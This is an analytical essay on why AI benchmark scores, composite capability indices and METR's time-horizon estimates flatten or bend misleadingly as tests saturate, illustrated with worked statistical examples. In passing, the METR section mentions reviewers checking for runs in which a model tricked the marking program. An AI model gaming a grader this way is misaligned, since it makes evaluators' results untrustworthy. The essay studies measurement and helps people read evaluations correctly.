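The larger figure is probably too high, because models can score above this ceiling. Anthropic's score of 93.9% means about 470 tasks passed, and a model can't pass that many without passing about 50 of the 82 faulty ones. Some of those tasks may only have been extremely difficult, as OpenAI's own description allows, but memorization must account for some of the passes. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce, for at least some tasks, the original human fix or exact details of the problem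 description, and a model that remembers the fix also knows the function name that the tests expect. The highest attainable score therefore depends on what each model saw in training, and no single value of u will correct the whole trend. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

Its recommended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, also had many broken tasks. When OpenAI later audited the public tasks, an AI-assisted review flagged 27.4% as broken and a team of engineers flagged 34.1%. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The best score was already 80.3%, so this share doesn't imply a ceiling of 70%. In 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Such faults raise scores, while over-strict tests lower them, and a single figure for "broken" tasks combines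 the two.

### When the last items are simply hard

Some plateaus occur because the remaining items are sound but much harder than the rest. Analysts who know about hidden ceilings may wrongly blame them for these plateaus too.

If 80% of a test's items have difficulty 0 and 20% have difficulty 8, models that start at capability 0 and gain one logit a year score 40%, 58%, 70%, 76%, 79%, 80%, 82%, 85%, 90%, 95% and 98%. The curve nearly stops at 80% and then climbs again. The plateau is accurate evidence that the models can't yet do hard tasks of the kind in the unsolved fifth of the test. But an analyst who saw only the first six scores might well decide that those items were faulty and that the test could no longer measure progress.

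The plateau is poor evidence about the pace of progress, though. The standard repair, converting scores to logits, fails here too, because the step from 79% to 80% converts to 0.09 logits when the true gain is a full logit. On a 500-item test of this design, the score would rise about 1.5 points over that year, with a standard error of 0.8 points. The results could have looked much the same if the models had stopped improving. Unlike a hidden ceiling, however, this kind of plateau ends if capability keeps rising.

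MirrorCode, a programming benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, has a similar structure. A model gets the documentation of an existing program and a working copy to experiment with, but not the source code, and has to rebuild the program so that it behaves identically. The programs range from trivial utilities to some with about 100,000 lines of code. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, said in the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the best models fairly reliably solved all but the very hardest tasks, which they had not completed. He was unsure whether a larger computing budget would be enough. If scores had flattened at that point, the cause would have been the size of the remaining programs, and designers could add even larger ones.

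Item-by-item results help to separate faulty items from hard ones. The strongest models do better than weak ones on a sound but difficult item, even if most still fail, but they do worse on an item with a wrong answer key, because they agree on the correct answer and are marked wrong. Land and Bikel used this difference to detect faulty items. They fitted two curves to the answers on each item, one with its upper limit forced to 1 and one with it forced to 0, and flagged the item if the second fitted better. They tested the method on answers from 114 models to 20,986 items across seven multiple-choice and preference benchmarks. GPT-5.4, weighing the judgements of several strong models, found that 95% of the 200 most strongly flagged items had wrong labels. Because this check also relied on AI models, it may share some of the detector's errors.

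The detector depends on strong and weak models getting different results, which may not happen on the hardest items. If every model fails an item, the results are the same whether the answer key is wrong or the problem is too hard for all of them. An expert then has to work out the answer independently. This is slow and expensive, and it is needed for the items that determine whether a plateau is real.

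## How composite indices bend when their component benchmarks saturate

A composite index is a quicker way to deal with ceilings than checking each benchmark item by item, because when models max out one test, they may still have room to improve on others. How well this works depends on how the index combines its components. A plain average rises more slowly as its easier benchmarks saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index holds up much better because saturated benchmarks lose most of their influence on it, but its estimates for the strongest models then depend on a few recent, hard benchmarks.

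### A plain weighted average

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, publishes a widely quoted average called the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components for version 5.0.1, in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Component | Weight | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Tasks from multi-week business projects |
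| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across several business apps |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes to open-source software |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks on a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific tasks on the command line |
| | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | 10% | Research-level physics problems |
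| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual questions, with credit for not making answers up |
| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Expert-level exam questions |

The index's weights stay the same however well models do. If every leading model scored 97% on Terminal-Bench, the benchmark would still make up a tenth of the index but would contribute almost nothing to the differences between those models.

AA-Briefcase reports an Elo rating, a chess-style number that rises when a model's work beats other models' work and has no natural maximum. Artificial Analysis imposes a ceiling when it fits this rating into the average, by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and cutting off anything outside the range from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 at its medium setting, which the company fixes at 1,000, therefore earns a quarter of the available 15 points. Every further 100 rating points add 0.75 to the index until the rating reaches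 2,500, after which improvement adds nothing. The company may move the 500-to-2,500 range as models improve.

Artificial Analysis also replaces components of its index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes version 4.0 as a turn from saturated knowledge tests to harder business tasks, with GPT-5.2 in the lead at 51. By the end of May 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 61 and GPT-5.5 had reached 60 on that version, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a page that republishes the company's scores. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1, on which the same two models scored 56 and 55 and the new Claude Fable 5 led with 60. A chart that joined the two versions into one line would show the best score falling from 61 to 60, even though Claude Fable 5 scored four points higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on the same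 version. A minor update in August, mainly new AI graders, also raised scores slightly, according to Artificial Analysis. Scores are comparable only within a version, unless someone links the versions through models tested on both.

### Steady progress through an average

Within one version of an index, the average bends for the same reason as a single benchmark's score, but over a longer period. Suppose an index gives equal weight to four benchmarks, with difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 5 logits, and the best model starts at capability 0 and gains one logit a year.

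| Year | A (difficulty 0) | B (1) | C (2) | D (5) | Average | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 1% | 22.4 | |
| 2 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 2% | 38.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 5% | 54.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 12% | 67.1 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 95% | 88% | 27% | 77.1 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 99% | 98% | 95% | 50% | 85.7 | 8.6 |
| 7 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 73% | 92.6 | 6.9 |
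| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 88% | 96.8 | 4.2 |

The index's yearly gain falls by almost half between year 3 and year 6. Yet benchmark D, the only one that still separates strong models, makes its largest gains in years 6 and 7, rising 23 points each year. Because D is a quarter of the index, each of those gains adds less than six points to the average. A breakthrough on the hardest component would be diluted in the same way.

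The index still bends if its average score is converted to logits. The converted gains are 0.75, 0.65, 0.55, 0.50, 0.58, 0.74 and 0.87, which looks like a slowdown followed by an acceleration, although the true gain is 1 every year. Converting each component before averaging would give the right answer if the scores had no noise. But on a 500-item test, the standard error of a converted score is 0.09 logits at 50% and 0.55 at 99.3%, and an equal-weighted average would count the noisiest components as much as the most precise ones. An index needs to give less weight to a benchmark as models approach its ceiling.

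### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with the logistic curve, adding a slope for each benchmark. The expected score of AI model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m - D_b)) = 1/(1 + e^(-α_b (C_m - D_b)))

C_m is the AI model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and about 35 more on WeirdML (slope 0.08), a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

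The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, developers or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding values that together make the observed scores likely.

This works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. Suppose, for simplicity, that all slopes are 1, and one model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 12% on a new one. It is two logits above the old benchmark's difficulty and two below the new one's, so the new benchmark is four logits harder. If a later model takes only the new benchmark and scores 50%, it must be two logits more capable than the earlier model. In the original study, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs, and overlaps like this made up for the missing scores.

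Benchmark scores do not fix the scale of the index, because the predicted scores stay the same if every capability and difficulty shifts by the same number, or if they all double and every slope halves. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now makes the difficulties sum to zero and the slopes average 1 (as a geometric mean), then rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An index point is therefore a twentieth of the distance between those two models, whose values have no uncertainty because they are fixed. A point may not represent the same amount of capability elsewhere on the scale.

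Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry moved the index to a Bayesian version in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It produces a range of plausible values for every quantity, and Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. Scores are assumed to follow a beta distribution, which covers values strictly between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI changes perfect scores to 0.999 and zeros to 0.001. It also excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. If there were too few hard benchmarks, this rule would leave the strongest models unrated, and the record would stop rising because those models were missing from the index.

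### Why Epoch AI calls it saturation-proof

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* advertised the index as "saturation-proof" because it combines benchmarks, which allows comparisons after individual ones have saturated.

Epoch AI assumes that a score scatters around its expected value μ with a standard deviation of 2σ_b × sqrt(μ(1-μ)), where σ_b is the scatter at a score of 50%. The expected score rises by α_b × μ(1-μ) for each index point. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly how precisely a single score locates a model:

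standard error of capability = 2σ_b / (α_b × sqrt(μ(1-μ)))

With a slope of 0.1 and a scatter of ten percentage points, a score of 50% places a model within about 4 index points, and a score of 98% within about 14. Scores are weighted by the inverse square of their error, so the saturated benchmark counts about a thirteenth as much as one at 50%. In the four-benchmark example, A, B and C would lose weight as they saturated, D would come to dominate the estimate, and the index would rise by one logit every year.

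Epoch AI notes that the scale has no maximum, which removes the artificial bend of a plain average. But the data will still hardly constrain estimates of the strongest models' capability unless those models score in the middle range on some benchmark.

Epoch AI ran into this problem in its separate index for cybersecurity. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were close to saturated, so the scores could easily have hidden Mythos Preview's large lead at turning software flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI explains that the gap became clear once new, unsaturated tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available, so the index did not need a new formula.

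### What sets the slope at the top

The general index also depends on a supply of new benchmarks. In July 2026 seven additions to Epoch AI's benchmark collection went into the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). New benchmarks keep the top of the scale measurable, but they also make the frontier's apparent speed depend a good deal on which benchmarks people choose and on the statistical fit.

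The fitted slope matters most. Suppose only one benchmark is still unsaturated, and the best score on it rises from 20% to 80% in a year. The frontier has gained 13 points if the benchmark's slope is 0.21, like ARC-AGI's, but 35 points if it is 0.08, like WeirdML's. Estimating the slope requires several models whose capabilities other benchmarks have already measured well. When those models have saturated the other benchmarks, there is little data for estimating the slope, and the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that it resembles the other benchmarks' slopes.

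Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models had done well on them and most scores lay on the flat lower part of the curve. As better models arrive, refitting the curve changes the estimated difficulty of these benchmarks and the estimated capabilities of the models tested on them. Epoch AI warns that a model's value can shift slightly even when its own scores haven't changed.

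Hidden ceilings also distort this index, because the curve in the formula runs up to 100% and scores can be adjusted beforehand only for ceilings that somebody has measured. Suppose a new model is ten index points better than its predecessor, and both take two equally noisy benchmarks with a slope of 0.1. On the sound benchmark, the score rises from 27% to 50%, which implies the correct gain of ten points. On the other, 6% of the items are impossible and the score rises from 89.5% to 92.3%, which implies a gain of 3.4. If the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, the index weights the sound benchmark more heavily and shows a gain of about eight points. With three such faulty benchmarks for every sound one, it shows a gain of about six and a half, which understates the progress by about a third.

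Ho and colleagues also point out that the index uses each benchmark's overall score, not the answers to individual questions. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its questions would count twice. Similarly, if several groups publish advanced mathematics tests in the same year, mathematics gains weight at the top of the scale, whether or not the extra weight is justified.

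The mix of benchmarks matters because models don't improve evenly at everything. Ho and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified than the index predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, while several Claude models fell short of their predicted scores on a test of locating photographs. A 2026 re-estimate replaced the single capability with four, which its makers labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and "legacy" question answering. It predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a one-number version did. But nobody had run the frontier models on the old tests that mainly define legacy question answering, so the estimates of how good those models are at it came from the assumption that each release improves on the last. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the fit needed assumptions of this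 kind to produce a single answer.

The published intervals suggest that the benchmarks provide less information about the most capable models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3, released in April 2025, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026. Part of the increase arises because uncertainty grows with distance from the two fixed models. Still, 6.4 points is more than five months of progress at the current rate, which is a lot of uncertainty when trying to detect a change of pace within the year.

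### The acceleration of 2024

In the index's best-known result, Epoch AI found that the frontier's growth accelerated from 8.3 points a year before April 2024 to 15.5 points a year afterwards.

The analysis started with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It fitted these with two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint. The researchers tried 5,000 possible dates for the breakpoint and chose the one with the smallest squared error, 8 April 2024. They compared this bent line with a single straight one using AIC and BIC, which weigh closeness of fit against the number of parameters. Both measures favoured the bent line, which also scored better on AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled datasets and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the breakpoint date.

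A search over thousands of dates will usually find some bend, even in noise, and AIC and BIC penalize the searched date too lightly because they count it as one ordinary parameter. Ho and colleagues had tested a similar procedure on simulated data. It detected a true doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when progress was steady. On real data, it also put the break in April 2024, with a speed-up of 1.95 times, just below their threshold of 2 for a detection.

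Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, so the earlier slope also rests on little data. The six models' scores rise from 104 in December 2021 to 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 17 points a year, and then only to 126.6 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The slope of 8.3 therefore averages a nearly flat year with a climb slightly faster than the average pace after the break. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, while no other model has led for much more than three months. The flat year may reflect how far ahead GPT-4 was as much as slow progress in the field. Epoch AI acknowledges that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the fast climb is as doubtful as the slope.

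Epoch AI tested the finding more thoroughly in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and judged each curve by how well it predicted later models left out of the fit. For three of the measures (the index, METR's time horizon and a new index built from individual mathematics questions), two separate lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The result held up when Epoch AI used all the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they had set records. This partly answers the worry about GPT-4, since the comparison no longer depends only on record-setters.

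### Could the benchmarks have produced the break?

The essay *General capability* objects that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models" and gives the 2024 acceleration as an example. The benchmarks are partly a product of the models they measure. Designers write tests that current models fail but their successors might pass, and developers train models on the kinds of task that well-known benchmarks contain. An index built from such tests would follow whatever developers are working on hardest.

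A change in the mix could then create a break in the index's trend even if no skill improves faster. Suppose one skill improves steadily by 6 index points a year and another by 18. If the slower skill supplies 80% of the index's information before 2024, the index grows by about 8.4 points a year. If reasoning models then prompt a wave of new tests for the faster skill, so that the shares swap, the index grows by about 15.6 points a year. The index's growth rates in this invented example roughly match Epoch AI's two slopes, although neither skill has sped up.

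Epoch AI's fourth measure fits this objection better than the other three. An index built from the WeirdML questions showed no acceleration, and a single straight line described it best. On WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in training. Epoch AI notes that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and training by trial and error works well. But Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break in the trend.

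Two measures partly address the objection. METR's time horizon, which rates difficulty by human working time, shows a speed-up of about 40% in October 2024. The mathematics index compares models question by question, so splitting a benchmark in two does not double its weight. Neither measure covers skills outside code and mathematics. A cleaner test would refit the index using only benchmarks published before 2024, but newer models have saturated many of those, so the refit would lose precision for the models that matter most to the test. There is good evidence that progress in mathematics and programming sped up in 2024, but much weaker evidence of a speed-up in AI ability overall, and the estimate that the pace "nearly doubled" deserves little trust.

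### The trend in 2026

According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year from GPT-4 onwards. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months.

Epoch AI's data, which run to mid-August 2026, include a small false alarm. Claude Fable 5 set the record of 162.5 on 9 June. Over the next two months, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, so the record stayed at 162.5 while the trend line rose to 164.5. Such pauses are ordinary because records rise in steps, and the three models' scores are well within each other's error margins. Extending the trend line gives about 170 for a record-setting model released at the end of 2026, with a 90% range of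 166 to 176.

### Anthropic's use of the slope

Anthropic uses an index of this kind to help judge its own pace. Its safety policy sets a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing the research, and the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace. Anthropic introduced the AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's index, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results and risks. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To measure acceleration, Anthropic splits the record-setting models at a chosen date, fits a line to each group and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

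The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models served as the breakpoint. Anthropic accepted that its progress had bent upward but not that AI had caused it. Staff who had worked on the advances said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from AI. Technical staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic took to mean less than a doubling of overall progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. The index can show when a bend happened but not why, so none of this evidence comes from it, and only Anthropic can check most of the evidence.

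Anthropic wrote that "the supply of benchmarks at the frontier is still a bottleneck" for the measure. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview's level, which left that model's score uncertain. Anthropic said the greatest source of uncertainty was its choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

By September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had changed its interpretation. The newer models lay above the old trend line by about the same margin as Mythos Preview, so it concluded that Mythos Preview had shifted the line upward once, without making later progress faster. A short series can't distinguish a one-time jump from faster progress. Suppose a company releases a model every three months and gains 10 points a year, except that one model gains 5 extra points. Measured from just before that model,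 the slope ratio is 3 on the day of release and 1.4 a year later, although the underlying pace never changed.

The September scores are also too imprecise to settle the matter. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0, and Opus 5 scored 160.7, with an interval from 157.4 to 167.1. Both intervals extend about twice as far above the estimate as below it. One would expect this when hard tests are scarce, because high scores on easier tests rule out a weak model but not a much stronger one. Anthropic doesn't explain the asymmetry, however, and the choice of benchmarks may contribute to it. The company has also stopped running its automated tests of AI research ability, since recent models have passed the best human results on many of them, so the judgement depends more on this index and on internal measures that the company mostly keeps private.

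Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's sometimes differ on recent progress. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics drives the top of Epoch AI's. Results also depend on which models are included. METR used Anthropic's index for the benchmark trend in its November 2026 assessment of the company and got a higher figure than the one in Anthropic's system card. Globaia attributes the difference mainly to newer models that METR included and Anthropic had not released.

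## Time-horizon estimates when the task suite has too few long tasks

When a model passes nearly every task in a suite, its percentage score flattens, but its estimated time horizon rises sharply and loses its upper bound, until the evaluator can no longer give a meaningful figure. METR reached that point in May 2026 and added no new models to its chart for the next six months.

### From task lengths to a horizon

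METR's estimates from the first half of 2026 use a suite of 228 tasks, which METR (2026) enlarged in January. To set each task's length, METR typically times about four people attempting it. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. The 29% figure comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley.

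Each AI model then attempts each task six to eight times, within limits on running time and on the amount of text it may produce. A program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the marking program. METR then assumes that the model's chance p of completing a task of length t is

p = σ(β(ln h - ln t)) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here σ is the logistic curve, and h is the model's 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed results most likely, which means maximising this sum over all tasks:

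sum of w × (S ln p + (1 - S) ln(1 - p))

S is the share of attempts the model passed. The weight w is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in the task's family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Given h and β, the horizon at any success rate q is h(1/q - 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of 0.6. On that curve it should pass 91% of 15-minute tasks, 82% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so they aren't separate measurements. Thomas Kwa, the lead author of the original paper, points out in a January 2026 note for METR that doing better on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, because it makes the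 curve shallower.

### Why the horizon does not flatten

If a model passes every attempt at every task, S is always 1 and the sum reduces to the total of w ln p. Raising h raises p on every task and so always improves the fit, which means no finite horizon fits best. The software will return whatever large number it had reached when it stopped searching.

Time-horizon estimates become unreliable well before a model gets a perfect score. Suppose a simplified suite has 100 tasks, 20 each at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and the slope is fixed at 1. The best-fitting time horizon h is then the one at which the predicted number of passes equals the actual number. The last column of the table gives a cruder estimate, the longest task length at which the model passes at least half the tasks.

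| Tasks passed (of 100) | Best-fitting 50% horizon | Longest length at least half passed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80 | 21 hours | 16 hours |
| 90 | 52 hours | 16 hours |
| 95 | 113 hours | 16 hours |
| 98 | 299 hours | 16 hours |
| 99 | 609 hours | 16 hours |
| 100 | no finite value | 16 hours |

The cruder rule stops rising at 16 hours, just as a percentage score stops at 100, so it would make steady progress look like a halt. The fitted horizon keeps rising, but it depends on fewer and fewer results. One extra pass adds about 12 minutes to the horizon if a model passes 50 tasks, but about 310 hours if it passes 98.

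Time-horizon estimates can also stop rising if some tasks are impossible. If five tasks in this suite were broken, no model could pass more than 95, and the estimate could not exceed 113 hours however capable models became.

As models improve, the upper end of the confidence interval becomes infinite before the time-horizon estimate does. When METR resamples its 228 tasks, a redrawn suite omits any given task about 37% of the time and three given tasks together about 5% of the time. So if a model fails only three tasks, about 5% of the redrawn suites contain no failures and give an infinite horizon. A 95% interval leaves only 2.5% of results above its upper end, so that end is infinite too. METR also resamples whole families of tasks, which makes a redrawn suite more likely to omit several long tasks at once.

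### The record in 2026

Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task. If horizons double every four months, the interval covers about 15 months of progress.

Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the suite was nearly saturated. In January, her median forecast for the best time horizon at the end of 2026 had been 24 hours. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. The five it never solved were therefore much of the reason the estimate was not higher.

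In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Nearly all of that interval lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, so the two results don't establish how much better the newer model was. At the same time, METR put a notice on the chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite." By August it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a horizon estimate.

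Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough long tasks to keep up. Long tasks are expensive to make, because each needs a design, a marking program and people to spend days on it. Long projects are also easier to divide among people. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a month-long software project may go faster if one person builds the checkout page and another the inventory panel. METR wants tasks that don't divide into independent pieces, and Cotra suspects that few projects lasting many months qualify. Her colleague proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

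### Six months without a figure

The record time horizon stays at its last value until a higher one appears. On METR's chart, that makes it 16 hours in both May and October 2026, which looks like a pause.

The flat stretch reflects the limit of what METR could measure. If the best horizon was exactly 16 hours in May and kept doubling every four months, it would have reached 27 hours in August and 45 in November. An analyst who enters all three values as 16, because the task suite can only show that each is at least 16, will get a fitted growth rate of zero. Statisticians call such values censored. The correct treatment is to keep them as lower bounds, which are compatible with both a halt and rapid progress.

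Some models have no published time horizon for reasons unrelated to the task suite. According to METR's page on time horizons, an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has limited capacity and may skip releases. It also publishes only estimates it can stand behind. A reader who finds no estimate for GPT-5.5 can't tell which reason applies, and so learns nothing about the model from the gap.

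Other evidence from the same months points to continued progress. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked. It relied mainly on a task modelled on a public contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic, which also had the chance to review and edit the summary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports another METR assessment that put the recent pace of capability gains at roughly twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate relies heavily on a composite index that also has too few hard tests.

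In November, Kinniment and colleagues resumed the measurements with a new suite of longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that draws on The Information, Faisal (2026) writes that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks in the new suite that take a person about a working week.

While the chart stood still, some analysts converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these conversions with horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. At 80% success, the converted figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. The conversion may be wrong, but the tasks also differ. METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, with clear goals and automatic marking, so even accurate horizons on its suite would be longer than those measured inside a company. The ratios are a good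 reason not to read the converted hours as a forecast of what models can do at work, but they don't show whether progress on METR's kind of task sped up or slowed down.

### How much the analysis changes the answer

When a task suite has few long tasks, time-horizon estimates depend heavily on choices that barely mattered before. Alexander Barry examined these choices in a March 2026 note for METR, prompted by a mistake in METR's code.

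The mistake was a penalty on steep curves, which is commonly used to keep a fit from following noise too closely. It made every curve a little too shallow. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and a shallow curve through those results reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the fit overestimated strong models' horizons. It also tended to underestimate weak models' horizons, and together the two errors made progress look slightly faster than it was. Removing the penalty on 3 March lowered the recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or a little over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time.

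Barry then tried other defensible choices. These are the results for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
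| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The 15-minute result is the oddest, because better performance leads to a lower horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with 0.7 where it predicts 50%, so a few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower. When Barry changed all those failures to passes, the slope rose from 0.6 to nearly 1. Both curves give about 60% success on six-hour tasks, but the shallow one falls to 50% at about 12 hours and the steep one at about nine. A developer could therefore release a model that is more reliable on trivial tasks and no worse on any other, and its measured horizon would fall by a quarter. Only Opus 4.6 showed a large effect, probably because its horizon was nearest the suite's upper limit.

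Barry also replaced the logistic curve with several others, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and a rolling average of success rates. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. To compare the curves, Barry fitted each one with a family of tasks left out and checked its predictions for that family, and the curve with a single slope shared by all models did best.

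METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving those tasks out changes the 50% horizon by no more than about 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, almost entirely because of five public research problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 passed one of these on every attempt, whereas its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at problems that involve optimising a number. If so, the lower figure is no more correct than the higher one, and the gap between them shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

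The estimate used for Opus 4.6 also changes how fast progress appears to be. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. The doubling time was therefore about two months if Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, but nearly five months if it reached 7 hours 11 minutes. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but people do read charts this way when a new point appears.

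Errors in the task lengths also push the estimates up. Barry found that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. With errors that large, the tasks listed as longest are there partly because someone overestimated them. Barry added extra noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, although Barry could not rule out anything between no change and a 60% drop. Barry also capped the recorded task lengths at eight hours. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so extreme overestimates of a few long tasks can't explain the high results.

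All of these figures fall inside METR's published interval, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But most of the changes lower the estimates for the newest models and leave those for older models roughly the same. If METR had adopted them all at once in March, the end of its curve would have bent downwards without any change in the models.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

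Critics often ask METR for time horizons at 99% success, because some work is only worth handing over to a machine that almost never fails. For Opus 4.6, the standard fit gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but counting every task under 15 minutes as passed raises it to about four minutes. The estimate can hardly be called a measurement when a handful of failures on trivial tasks changes it more than tenfold.

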